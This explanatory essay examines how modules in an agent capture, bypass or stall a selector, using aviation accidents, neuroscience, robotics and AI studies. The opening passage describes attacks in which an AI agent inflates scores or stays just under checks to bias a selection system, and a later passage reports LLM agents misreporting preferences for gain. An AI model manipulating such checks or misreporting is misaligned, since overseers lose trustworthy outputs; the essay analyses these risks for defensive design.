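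*Towards Selection as Power* (2026), by de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz of the Santander bank's AI lab, calls this influence "selection power" and proposes a system to limit it. A fixed program draws up the list of options, so the AI agent can't leave any out. The agent scores the options and writes reasons for and against each. A second fixed program evens out scores that are too widely spread, removes weak options and holds a weighted lottery among the rest. A final step requires arguments on both sides and shuffles the order.

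The researchers tested the system on 15 tasks in fraud detection, payments monitoring and business reviews. They counted an attack as successful if it biased what the system presented without causing it to block its output. With every protection switched on, 45.3% of attacks succeeded. The next table gives the averages for each attack across all the versions of the system they compared, including those with protections removed or tightened.

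| What the attack did | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Inflated the favoured option's scores | 83.3% |
| Set every score just above the minimum | 74.8% |
| Varied the scores to probe the lottery | 34.4% |
| Skewed the reasons towards the favoured option | 30.0% |
| Tried to change the order of presentation | 0% |

The system blocked its output in the other 16.7% of runs with inflated scores, so this attack worked whenever the system presented an output. Removing the protection against widely spread scores raised the overall success rate only from 45.3% to 49.3%. Two stricter versions stopped every attack, but only by blocking every output.

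These results weakly support the claim that the system "prevents deterministic outcome capture". The researchers measured how often the most favoured option appeared, then subtracted the share it would have had if all the presented options had been equally likely. The average was 0.814 with every protection on, so the favoured option appeared in more than 81% of runs. The lottery leaves some chance of a different result. But the measure was also high when nobody attacked the system, and a selector that reliably presented the best option would score highly too, so a high score doesn't distinguish a captured selector from a good one.

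The researchers also claim that the system limits an agent's influence compared with conventional designs, but they didn't test a conventional design. No people took part in the experiments, so the 30.0% for skewed reasons measures how often the reasons got through, not whether they would change anyone's decision. The researchers also didn't attack the program that draws up the options, because they considered its separation from the agent sufficient. The separation stops the agent from withholding options, but whoever writes the program can still withhold them.

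### False evidence in the cockpit

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 with 135 people on board crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine people died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to a false height reading and the crew's failure to notice and correct its effects in time.

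The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left one and switched to the right one only if the left reported a fault. At about 2,000 feet, the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet and marked it as valid. The autothrottle has a mode that cuts power just before touchdown, normally below 27 feet. The false reading met the height condition and the position of the wing flaps met another, so the autothrottle reduced the engines to minimum power.

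Meanwhile, the right autopilot was using the right altimeter, which gave the correct height. It kept the aircraft on the path to the runway by raising the nose as the speed fell. The autopilot was working to keep the aircraft flying while the other automatic system controlled the engines as if it were landing, and neither system compared the two heights.

The pilots could have overruled the autothrottle, but its error was hard to notice. The aircraft had approached the normal descent path from above, so it needed to lose height and speed. For about 75 of the last 100 seconds before the stall warning, the crew expected low engine power. Then, while working through a late landing checklist, they missed several signs that the speed had fallen too far.

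The stall warning came at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttle levers forward, but the captain took over the controls, probably interrupting the push. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the levers back. By the time the crew selected full power, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft had stalled and was too low to recover.

The autothrottle was choosing between holding speed and cutting power, and one false input from the altimeter made it choose against the goal of a safe landing. The altimeter is a sensor rather than a module in the sense used here, because it doesn't propose actions, but a module that controlled the same input could have captured the autothrottle in the same way.

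From 2006, new aircraft of this type had software that allowed the landing mode only if the two altimeters agreed to within 20 feet. On the accident flight, their readings differed by about 2,000 feet. The software didn't work with the older autothrottle on the accident aircraft and about 1,200 others. With only two altimeters, the software couldn't identify the faulty one, but it didn't need to, because staying out of the landing mode was safer whenever the readings differed widely.

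Comparing sources helps only if they don't share a fault. Ma and colleagues list "false corroboration from shared provenance" as a risk, meaning that several reports seem to confirm one another but come from the same source. If both altimeters had sent −8 feet, comparing them would have shown no discrepancy.

### Accident, training pressure and strategy

The evidence is strongest for accidental capture, because it includes a fatal crash and many smaller incidents. The aircraft that crashed had recorded 148 false altimeter readings in 1,143 flights over ten months, and its landing mode had come on too early on two earlier flights. Boeing had reviewed similar cases in 2004 and concluded that they weren't a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in. Until the crash, crews with similar altimeter problems had always solved them (Dutch Safety Board, 2010), which hid how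 much depended on the crew.

Training can produce inflated numbers without any fault or mismatch. Q-learning, a common method of estimating Q-values, calculates a module's values as if that module will choose all of the agent's later actions. Gupta and colleagues call this the "illusion of control". In Simpkins's example, FindFood's Q-value for going left is 0.62, based on FindFood then turning the rabbit back towards the food. If AvoidWolf kept the rabbit moving away forever, FindFood would get a reward of −0.1 on every step, and the true value of going left would be −1.0.

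Russell and Zimdars found that training modules this way makes the whole agent behave worse. They recommend Sarsa, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes. With Sarsa and comparable rewards, the additive selector reaches the best overall policy. This is solid evidence that ordinary training can distort a module's estimates, but it doesn't establish that the distortion grows until one module dominates, since a module may overestimate all its options by similar amounts.

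Modules would face stronger pressure to capture the selector if training rewarded them for winning control. Humphrys found that modules with larger differences between their rewards win in more situations. His search kept the reward sizes that helped the whole robot. A search that instead kept the reward sizes that won each module the most control would have pushed every module towards the largest rewards allowed.

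*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes a similar pressure between separate AI agents. It argues that a caller can see what an agent advertises but not what it can do, so an agent whose developer has paid to make it reliable looks the same as one that exaggerates. The reliable agent earns nothing extra and eventually loses out. This is an economic argument, and it applies most clearly to open networks in which callers have no record of the agents' past work.

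A strategic module would go further and adjust its reports to the selector's rule. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested whether language-model agents do this when they rank the places they want and a rule assigns places based on the rankings. Under the "Boston" rule, which fills places with first-choice applicants first, someone who honestly ranks a popular option first can miss out on their second choice as well. The agents misreported their preferences extensively under this rule when doing so served their interests. Under rules that make honesty the best policy, they reported truthfully more consistently than people do.

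This is direct evidence that current AI systems can work out when a false report would benefit them and then make one. However, the agents were separate participants with their own interests, not modules that shared a body or an employer. There is much less evidence that a module inside a larger agent would develop such a strategy without a prompt or reward that encouraged it. The attacks on Santander's system aren't evidence of this either, because the researchers wrote them.

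Those attacks show that the choice of protection depends on the cause of capture. A faulty altimeter doesn't adapt to the check that catches it, so a 20-foot limit works well. A module that knows the limit can stay just inside it. The attack that set every score slightly above the minimum did this and succeeded about 75% of the time. Years of catching accidental faults are therefore poor evidence that a check would stop a module that has learned how the check works.

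## How can a module act without the selector's permission?

A module can bypass the selector even if every salience is accurate, so protecting the selector from misleading signals doesn't prevent this failure. The module may have its own path to the muscles or motors, or it may start an action that the selector tries to cancel too late. It may also change its surroundings so that the selector, working correctly, gives control to a different module.

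### A separate path to the muscles

Many fish have a pair of giant neurons in the brainstem, called Mauthner cells, that trigger an emergency escape. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* describes how a nerve carrying signals from the ear connects directly to a Mauthner cell, whose fibre crosses to the other side of the body and activates the motor neurons there. A single impulse contracts the muscles along that side almost simultaneously. This bends the fish into a C shape, away from the threat, and a flick of the tail then drives it clear. The fish starts to move within milliseconds of detecting the threat.

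According to *Reticulospinal Systems for Tuning Motor Commands*, the group of neurons that includes Mauthner cells lies between the spinal cord and the brain centres that select movements. The ear connects directly to Mauthner cells, so a sound can trigger an escape without the signal passing through those centres first.

Letting a module act without the selector's permission breaks the security principle that every action must be checked, but checking takes time. The circuits for ordinary swimming can't respond to a predator fast enough on their own, according to *Principles Governing Locomotion in Vertebrates*. *Development of the Acoustically Evoked Behavioral Response in Larval Plainfin Midshipman Fish* reports that fish without Mauthner cells often startle much later. A fish that flees from a harmless splash wastes a little energy, while one that flees too late may die. If being caught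 is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the reflex is worth having as long as it saves the fish more than once for every 1,000 false alarms.

The escape circuit does some arbitration of its own, because the reflex can still conflict with what the fish was already doing. *Behavioral pieces of neuroethological puzzles* describes inhibitory cells that block the muscles on the side facing the threat. Without this inhibition, ongoing swimming or the other Mauthner cell could make both sides contract at once and ruin the escape.

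It is less clear how much speed the Mauthner cell adds. *The archerfish predictive C-start* reports that studies repeatedly found some equally fast and powerful escapes after the cells were removed, and that some researchers have argued a few extra milliseconds wouldn't affect survival anyway. Not all escapes are automatic. Zebrafish also have a slower, more variable escape, which *Prepontine non-giant neurons drive flexible escape behavior in zebrafish* links to weaker threats. Animals often detect a predator well before they flee.

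Whether a module should bypass the selector depends on how much delay the selector would add and how much harm a mistaken action would do. The halt line in Brooks's robot, which could only make the robot stop, was a good candidate by that test.

### Hands that act on their own

Some people with frontal lobe damage pick up and use objects just because they are within reach. They may comb their hair, for example, without being asked or having a reason to. Neurologists call this *utilisation behaviour*. In the related *anarchic hand* syndrome, one hand makes smooth, purposeful movements that the person doesn't intend. *The Role of White Matter Disconnection* lists grasping, compulsive use of tools and conflict between the two hands among the typical signs. Patients generally recognise the hand as their own, even though they can't control it.

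*Structural connectivity in a paediatric case of anarchic hand syndrome* sets out two explanations for the syndrome. In the first, an area near the middle of the frontal lobes produces willed movements, and an area further to the side produces movements in response to things the person sees or touches. Damage to the middle area leaves the opposite hand under the control of these cues. In the second, damage to the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, prevents the dominant half from controlling the non-dominant hand. The child's brain scans supported the second explanation, although connections in the middle frontal areas were also abnormal.

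Only the second explanation clearly describes a bypass, because one half of the brain can still move the hand while control from the other half no longer reaches it. In the first explanation, the selector itself may be damaged. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* suggests that surroundings activate movements that these patients fail to suppress. The patients would then resemble the rats that couldn't help turning towards a touch after researchers disabled the brake on that movement.

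The cases show that a person can carry out a well-coordinated, purposeful action without intending to. They are much weaker evidence about where the brain's selector is. *Utilization Behavior* compiles cases published between 1983 and 2012, with damage in 17 regions ranging from the frontal lobes to the thalamus. One explanation may not fit every patient, since the review *Alien Hand* cites a 2025 study that identified five patterns of behaviour. Patients' accounts of their intentions are also imperfect evidence, because some people with Huntington's disease experience involuntary movements as voluntary.

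### Too late to cancel

A selector can have full authority over an action and still fail to stop it in time. Psychologists study this with the *stop-signal task*. A person presses a left or right key to match an arrow on a screen. On about a quarter of trials, a stop signal replaces the arrow after a short delay, and the person must hold back the response. The computer lengthens the delay after each successful stop and shortens it after each failure, so people stop about half the time.

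When someone stops successfully there is no movement to time, so researchers need a model to work out how long stopping takes. Logan and Cowan proposed the standard one in 1984. In their *race model*, the arrow starts a "go" process and the stop signal starts a "stop" process. If the go process finishes first, the movement escapes. In symbols, it escapes if

go time < delay + stopping time.

*A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) explains how to estimate the stopping time. Suppose someone completes 200 ordinary trials and fails to stop on 45% of stop trials. Since 45% of 200 is 90, the stop process must finish at about the same time as the 90th-fastest ordinary response. If that response took 480 milliseconds (ms) and the average delay before the stop signal was 250 ms, stopping took 480 − 250 = 230 ms.

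The next table shows how many movements would escape at other delays if stopping always took 230 ms. The response times are invented.

| Delay before stop signal | Stop process finishes | Ordinary responses faster than this | Movements that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 330 ms | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| 200 ms | 430 ms | 52 of 200 | 26% |
| 250 ms | 480 ms | 90 of 200 | 45% |
| 300 ms | 530 ms | 128 of 200 | 64% |
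| 400 ms | 630 ms | 178 of 200 | 89% |

A stop signal has no effect if it arrives less than 230 ms before the movement. Some machine actions, such as sending an email, may be impossible to cancel once they start, so a selector has to check them in advance.

An early stop signal doesn't guarantee success either. Verbruggen and colleagues note that people sometimes respond even when the stop signal appears together with the arrow, which suggests that the stop process sometimes never starts. If this happened on 10% of stop trials, the proportion of movements that are not stopped at a delay of 100 ms would rise from 5% to 14.5%, and no signal, however early, could bring it below 10%.

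### Do going and stopping affect each other?

*Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* distinguishes two kinds of independence that the race model assumes between the two processes. *Context independence* means that the stop signal doesn't change how quickly the go process runs. *Stochastic independence* means that the time one process takes on a given trial is unrelated to the time the other takes.

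If the stop signal slowed the go process, the estimated stopping time would be too short. Suppose the signal added 30 ms to every response in the example. At a delay of 250 ms, a movement would then escape only if it would normally have taken less than 450 ms. The calculation would give a stopping time of 200 ms instead of 230 ms, so anyone relying on it would overestimate how late they could cancel an action.

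A basic check is that movements that escape should be faster on average than ordinary ones, because only the fast ones beat the stop process. In *Irrelevant angry faces impair response inhibition*, escaped movements took 685 ms on average, compared with 727 ms for ordinary responses, and only one of the 54 participants failed the check. Passing it doesn't prove that the processes are independent, since escaped movements could be slowed slightly and still be faster than ordinary ones.

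Bissett and colleagues reported results that researchers have interpreted as violations of context independence, but a later study by Doekemeijer and colleagues found no violations. The complexity of the task may explain the difference. Verbruggen and Logan (2015) argued in *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* that going and stopping can compete for the same limited mental capacity. This competition may matter most when a person has to work out whether a signal means "stop" or should be ignored.

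Independence also seems to fail when people have to stop one movement but continue another. In *Restart errors reaction time of a two-step inhibition process*, it held only when people had to stop both movements. The proposed explanation is that people stopped everything and then restarted the movement they were supposed to continue, making some errors during the restart. The simple race model is therefore better supported for an emergency stop than for a selector that has to stop one module and leave the others running.

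### Influence through the world

Suppose a security robot has a patrol module and a recharge module, and the selector determines which of them controls the wheels. Patrol always has a salience of 0.60, and the salience of recharging is 1 minus the battery level, so recharging takes over when the battery falls below 40%. It then keeps control until the battery is full, which takes two hours.

The patrol module also controls a lamp, which the selector does not govern. The robot uses 10% of its battery per hour with the lamp dim and 20% with it bright.

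| | Dim lamp | Bright lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Battery level when recharging takes over | Just under 40% | Just under 40% |
| Is the selector's choice correct? | Yes | Yes |
| Patrol time per charge | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| Share of time on patrol | 75% | 60% |

If the patrol module learns from a reward for clear pictures, it may learn to keep the lamp bright. This drains the battery faster, so the robot spends more time in its dock and less time guarding the building. This can happen even if the module has no representation of the battery or the selector.

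A record of the selector's decisions would look normal, because every battery reading is accurate and every choice follows the rule. A second battery sensor would only confirm the first. The only clue in the record is how often the robot recharges, which an engineer could easily blame on an old battery. To find the cause, the engineer would need to also record the lamp's use, or keep the lamp dim for a few days and compare how often the robot recharges.

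Something similar happened in the cylinder-gathering robot at high levels of simulated dopamine, when the cylinder-seeking module gained control by pushing the robot away from the wall it was following.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software that could push an aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots call the stabiliser's setting the *trim*. Boeing added MCAS because the 737 MAX's new engines affected how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were retracted.

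The pilots were in effect the selector, and they had three ways to overrule automatic trim. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted automatic nose-down trim. Thumb switches on the column let the pilots trim the other way. A pair of cutout switches removed power from the trim motor.

KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, explains in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that Boeing exempted MCAS from the usual interruption when a pilot pulls back on the control column. MCAS was meant to push the nose down while a pilot was pulling it up, so the interruption would have stopped it just when Boeing wanted it to act. Pilots could still stop MCAS with the thumb switches, but it could start again five seconds later if the angle reading was still high.

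The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On 29 October 2018, the sensor it used on Lion Air flight 610 was reading about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. When MCAS first activated, the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds, but the stabiliser moved for ten seconds in all.

The crew extended the flaps for a while and then retracted them, after which MCAS activated 21 times in just over five minutes. The crew used the thumb switches against it each time, and the captain mostly kept the trim above 5 units, where 0 is fully nose-down. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short:

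| MCAS activation (UTC) | Nose-down command | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest trim | Pull on column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | – |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds in total | 2.9 | 65 pounds |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds |

The pull eventually reached 103 pounds, well above the 75 pounds that US rules allow for a short effort, but it wasn't enough. Another activation began a second before the flight recorder stopped, and all 189 people on board died.

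Another crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. It took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to use the cutout switches. When the captain restored power, the nose-down trim resumed almost at once, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. But he didn't report using the switches, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The crew of flight 610 could have blocked MCAS but had little chance to find out that they needed to. Several false warnings distracted them, and MCAS kept stopping and restarting, whereas the standard emergency checklist was for continuous trim movement.

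Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots could counter a false activation with the column alone and would then quickly correct the trim. Boeing first limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement and tested a false activation of that size in a simulator. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees without repeating the test. Two uncorrected activations of that size could move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that the crew would completely undo each one.

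On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false reading, killing all 157 people on board. The left sensor gave an angle of 74.5 degrees while the right gave 15.3 degrees. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the left sensor's vane. The crew used the cutout switches, so the third MCAS command didn't move the stabiliser, according to the Aviation Safety Network. But the switches also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, and the crew found they couldn't trim by hand. KNKT's summary of the early findings lists four automatic commands and three stabiliser movements. Since the third command had no effect, the fourth must have moved the stabiliser, which means the motor had power again.

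The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, examined how MCAS had gained approval. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that several risk analyses had mostly covered individual subsystems instead of the whole aircraft. The approval process covered what Boeing had changed and what those changes affected. It left out the angle-of-attack sensors because they were neither new nor affected by MCAS, even though MCAS depended on them. The panel recommended that regulators also examine anything that affects the changed parts.

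Boeing redesigned MCAS to act only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Boeing's *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* confirms that pulling back on the column still doesn't interrupt MCAS's nose-down trim. But Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so pilots who pull back should now be able to keep the nose up even if they don't recognise that MCAS is acting.

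## Why do selectors stall or switch back and forth?

A selector can leave the agent stuck even when it receives accurate signals and controls every route to the motors. It may take too long to choose between nearly equal options, or it may immediately choose to stay put. Modules can also wait for one another. These failures can look the same from outside, but a fix for one often doesn't work for another.

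### No guaranteed deadline

Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no physical device can guarantee a choice between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on a continuously varying quantity, such as the difference between two saliences. The name comes from the story of a donkey that starves midway between two bales of hay.

The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and the donkey starts at x, either at a bale or between them. Let Aₜ(x) be its position after t seconds. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that a tiny change in the starting point makes only a tiny change in the later position, as in most of physics. Aₜ(x) then takes every value between 0 and 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. Some starting points therefore leave the donkey between the bales after t seconds, even if t is long enough for it to starve.

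This can happen in a selector that uses mutual inhibition, because a module's lead grows in proportion to its size, so a smaller lead takes longer to become decisive. Suppose the lead doubles every nanosecond (a billionth of a second) and the choice is complete when it reaches 1. A lead of 0.5 takes one nanosecond and a lead of 0.001 takes about ten. With no lead, the circuit never decides. If the starting lead is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the chance that the circuit is still undecided after t nanoseconds is 2⁻ᵗ. The table applies this formula to a circuit that makes a million choices a second.

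| Time allowed | Chance of no decision | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nanoseconds | 1 in 1,000 | A thousandth of a second |
| 30 nanoseconds | 1 in a billion | 18 minutes |
| 60 nanoseconds | 1 in a billion billion | 37,000 years |

Electronic engineers call such a circuit an arbiter. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* describes one as a box with two buttons that has to report which button someone pressed first. A computer has a similar problem when another device signals for attention, because it has to decide before its next instruction whether the signal is on. The wire might carry 0 volts for "off" and 5 volts for "on", and the computer may check it just as it is at 2.5 volts. Some of the computer's circuits may then treat the signal as on and others as off. It doesn't matter whether the computer deals with the device now or one instruction later, but all its circuits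 need the same answer.

Engineers make this failure rare by allowing more time for the decision. For example, the computer can decide whether to respond after the third instruction from now instead of the next one. In a well-designed circuit, the chance of failure falls exponentially with the extra time, as in the table. Lamport suspects that some computers failed once or twice a week before designers understood the problem.

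A near-tie that would stall an analogue circuit doesn't stall a program that compares two stored numbers, because a sensor has already turned the continuous signal into separate values. The program quickly picks 0.601 over 0.600. But if sensor noise changes each number by 0.002, the next comparison may go the other way, so the program can switch back and forth between the two options.

### When staying put gets the highest score

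An agent can also stall without a tie. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) studies selectors that sum the Q-values of several modules, as in Russell and Zimdars's design.

Imagine an agent in a room with two exits. Leaving by the first earns module 1 a reward of r₁, leaving by the second earns module 2 a reward of r₂, and either choice ends the task. The agent can also stay in the room for one step. Module 1 calculates the value of staying as if it will choose the next action. It would then take its own exit one step late, so it values staying at γr₁. Module 2 values staying at γr₂ for the same reason. The selector adds up the values:

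- staying: γ(r₁ + r₂)
- first exit: r₁
- second exit: r₂

With r₁ = r₂ = 1 and γ = 0.9, staying scores 1.8 and each exit scores 1, so the agent stays. Nothing has changed on the next step, so it stays again and never collects either reward. Each module's plan would work on its own, but the score for staying counts both rewards even though the agent can't leave by both exits.

Laroche and colleagues call this an *attractor*. It can occur even when the rewards are unequal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agent leaves only if one reward is more than nine times the other. Random tie-breaking doesn't help, because staying scores clearly higher than leaving. The agent can also wander forever among several states that all have this property.

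The cause is the "illusion of control" that Gupta and colleagues described. The modules overestimate the value of staying but not of exiting, because nothing follows an exit. The selector therefore stays when it would otherwise exit.

Laroche and colleagues prove that there can be no attractor if every module is *progressive*, meaning that it never regards an action as worse than losing a turn. In symbols,

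Q(x, a) ≥ γ maxᵦ Q(x, b)

for every state x and action a. Modules that each look after one job in a schedule can meet this condition, because work on another job only delays their own. The two exits break it, since module 1 gets 0 from the second exit but expects 0.9 after losing a turn. Navigation usually breaks it too, because a step towards one goal is often a step away from another.

Another of their theorems covers navigation tasks in which moves have predictable results, the agent can undo each move, and rewards are never negative. These tasks have no attractor if γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of possible actions. With four directions, the limit is 1/3. A γ that low keeps the agent from getting stuck but makes it almost ignore distant rewards, since a reward of 1 five steps away counts as only 0.004.

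The alternative is to change what modules assume about the next action. The table shows the effect on the two exits, with rewards of 1 and γ = 0.9.

| What each module assumes will follow | Score for staying | Score for each exit |
|---|---|---|
| Its own preferred action | 1.80 | 1 |
| A random action | 0.86 | 1 |
| The action the selector will really choose | 0.90 | 1 |

The last method resembles Sarsa, which Russell and Zimdars recommended. Laroche and colleagues call the last method *empathic* planning and prove that it leads to the best overall policy if every module has information about the whole situation. But designers often use modules because each can learn faster from a small part of the situation, and such a module can't reliably predict the selector's choice. The proof then no longer applies, although learning converged in all the experiments Laroche and colleagues ran. If modules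 instead assume that actions will be random, they avoid this difficulty but become too cautious. A module might refuse to cross a bridge because a series of random steps could end in a fall.

The researchers tested these methods in a simplified version of Pac-Man with 75 possible places for fruit, a module for each place, and two ghosts that moved at random. When each module assumed that it alone would control the player and γ was 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stopped. It moved only to dodge ghosts, which it did perfectly, so a test that measured only safety would have missed the fault.

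With γ = 0.4, the same method played almost perfectly, even though that value exceeds the theorem's limit of 1/3 and touching a ghost brings a penalty. But distant fruit counted for so little that a little random noise in the rewards could hide its value. Empathic planning with γ = 0.9 also played almost perfectly, and did better than the short-sighted method even with ten times as much noise.

### Forces that cancel

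Robots that add up forces can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose a goal pulls a robot forwards with a strength of 1, and a wall in between pushes it back with a strength of 1/d², where d is the distance to the wall in metres. The forces cancel at 1 metre. The net force is 0.17 forwards at 1.1 metres and 0.23 backwards at 0.9 metres, so the robot returns to the same spot even after a small nudge, which would usually end a near-tie. Roboticists call this spot a *local minimum*.

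Koren and Borenstein (1991) studied this and related problems with the robot CARMEL in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*. The best-known traps were dead ends, such as the inside of a U-shaped obstacle. The robot could also fail to get through a doorway, because the repulsive forces from its two sides add up to a force pointing straight back from the opening.

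Simple rules for escaping a trap tended to produce roundabout paths. Koren and Borenstein instead had the steering program call a separate planner when it detected a trap. The planner can get the robot out because it compares whole routes, whereas the sum of forces depends only on the robot's current position.

They also found that adding forces could make the robot swerve from side to side. CARMEL adjusted smoothly to a point where one wall of a wide corridor jutted out, but in a narrow corridor the same change caused growing swerves that ended in a collision. The researchers had entered the walls into the robot's map by hand, so sensor errors didn't cause the swerving.

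The main cause was delay. For a robot moving alongside a single wall, they derived an approximate condition for stable steering:

N × V × (τ + T) < 1.

V is the robot's speed, τ is the lag in its steering motor, and T is the time between updates. N measures how sharply the commanded direction changes as the robot moves towards or away from the wall. At 0.8 metres a second, with τ = 0.3 seconds and T = 0.065 seconds, CARMEL travels 0.29 metres during the combined delay. N therefore has to stay below about 3.4 radians per metre, a limit that doubles if the speed is halved.

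Tests at low speed can therefore hide the fault, and Koren and Borenstein criticised researchers who relied on slow robots or simulations. Koren and Borenstein themselves stopped adding forces altogether and developed a different method.

### The freezing robot

A robot moving through a dense crowd has to reach its goal without hitting anyone. Its planner may judge every path forward unsafe, so the robot stops or takes a detour even though there is usually a way through. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) argued that uncertain predictions contribute little to this "freezing robot" problem.

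*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) explains why even perfect predictions wouldn't keep a robot from stalling in a crowd. If the planner knows exactly where everyone will walk but treats those paths as fixed, each extra person takes up more of the floor, so the best remaining path can only get worse. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder could then block the robot's way, even if they would step aside for it, as people do for one another to get through crowds.

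Trautman's planner therefore predicts the robot's path and other people's paths together. It starts with a separate prediction for each path and gives less weight to combinations in which two paths come close at the same moment. He rejected the simpler assumption that everyone will give way to the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive. If someone doesn't make room, the planner's new observations outweigh its prediction of cooperation, and the robot goes around.

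He tested several planners in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where the robot had to travel six metres. A run counted as unsafe if he had to stop the robot to prevent a collision. The planner without a model of cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for the best cooperative planner. The planner without the model often made the robot move slowly along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise to avoid hitting them.

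The comparison exaggerates the benefit of cooperation because the first planner faced denser crowds. If the cooperative planner had faced those crowds and failed at the same rate at each density, its overall failure rate would have been about 32% instead of 19%. That is still about half the first planner's 63%, but all five of the cooperative planner's runs above about 0.8 people per square metre were unsafe. Trautman also decided himself when to stop the robot, which could have biased the results.

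*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reports that a simpler planner, which drove straight ahead and only adjusted the robot's speed, failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

Newer planners freeze much less often, at least in simulation. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a neural network on crowds of 11 to 16 simulated people in a space of nine square metres, then tested it with up to 21. During training, they reduced the penalty for being near each person as the crowd grew, so that the combined penalty wouldn't make the network too cautious. The robot was frozen less than 1% of the time.

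With 21 people, the new planner reached its goal without a collision in 86% of runs. It almost always reached its goal, so most of the other runs must have included a collision. ORCA, a standard planner, reached its goal without a collision in 75% of runs, even though it had everyone's exact position and speed. *TASC* (2026) explains that ORCA assumes each party takes half the responsibility for avoiding a collision.

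Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HiCrowd*, had a robot follow groups of people already heading roughly its way. In one simulation, the people replayed recorded movements and didn't react to the robot:

| Result | Follows groups | Heads straight for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal safely | 88% | 76% |
| Collided | 12% | 9% |
| Ran out of time | 0% | 15% |
| Share of time steps frozen | 0.1% | 5.6% |

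Following groups was better overall, but some runs that would have ended in a delay may have ended in a collision instead. The robot also made 20 trips across a busy museum without a collision or a noticeable freeze, while a supervisor held its handle. That result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

### Modules that wait for one another

Suppose a household robot has one selector for its wheels and another for its camera. The driving module controls the wheels but needs the camera to check the way ahead. The arm module controls the camera but needs the wheels to get closer to a cup. Neither module releases what it controls while it waits for the other, so the robot doesn't move.

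In 1971, the computer scientists Edward Coffman, Michael Elphick and Arie Shoshani described four conditions that must all hold for this kind of deadlock to occur. A designer can prevent it by removing any one of them, but each option has a drawback.

| Condition | How to remove it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Mutual exclusion*: only one module can use a resource at a time | Let modules share the wheels | Their commands may interfere |
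| *Hold and wait*: a module keeps one resource while waiting for another | Make modules claim everything they need at once | Resources sit idle |
| *No preemption*: nothing can take a resource away from a module | Let a selector take the wheels back | A task may stop at a dangerous point |
| *Circular wait*: the modules wait for one another in a loop | Make every module claim the camera before the wheels | Modules may have to claim resources before they need them |

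Both selectors in the robot are working correctly. Each has given its resource to one module and is protecting that module from interruption. But neither has enough information to detect the deadlock. A component that records which module is waiting for which could find the loop.

### Priority inversion on Mars

NASA's Mars Pathfinder spacecraft landed on 4 July 1997. A few days later, its computer began to reset itself. Each reset forced engineers to postpone the rest of the day's activities.

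The computer's operating system was a selector with fixed priorities. When several tasks were ready to run, it gave the processor to the one with the highest priority. Some tasks also shared a communication channel, protected by a software lock that only one task could hold at a time. The resets happened like this:

1. A low-priority task that handled weather data took the lock.
2. Tasks of medium priority became ready and interrupted it before it could release the lock.
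3. A high-priority task that distributed data needed the lock and had to wait.
4. The medium-priority tasks kept running, so the weather task couldn't finish and release the lock.
5. Another task checked whether the data distribution had finished on time. It hadn't, so the computer reset itself.

Engineers call this *priority inversion* because medium-priority tasks in effect delay a high-priority one. The operating system followed its ranking at every step. There was no circular wait, and the weather task would eventually have released the lock, but too late.

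The engineers reproduced the fault on a copy of the system on Earth, then changed a setting on the spacecraft to turn on *priority inheritance*. With this setting, a task holding a lock temporarily receives the priority of the most important task waiting for that lock, so the weather task could finish quickly and release it. The team had seen such resets before the landing but couldn't reproduce them then, because they depended on exactly when each task ran.

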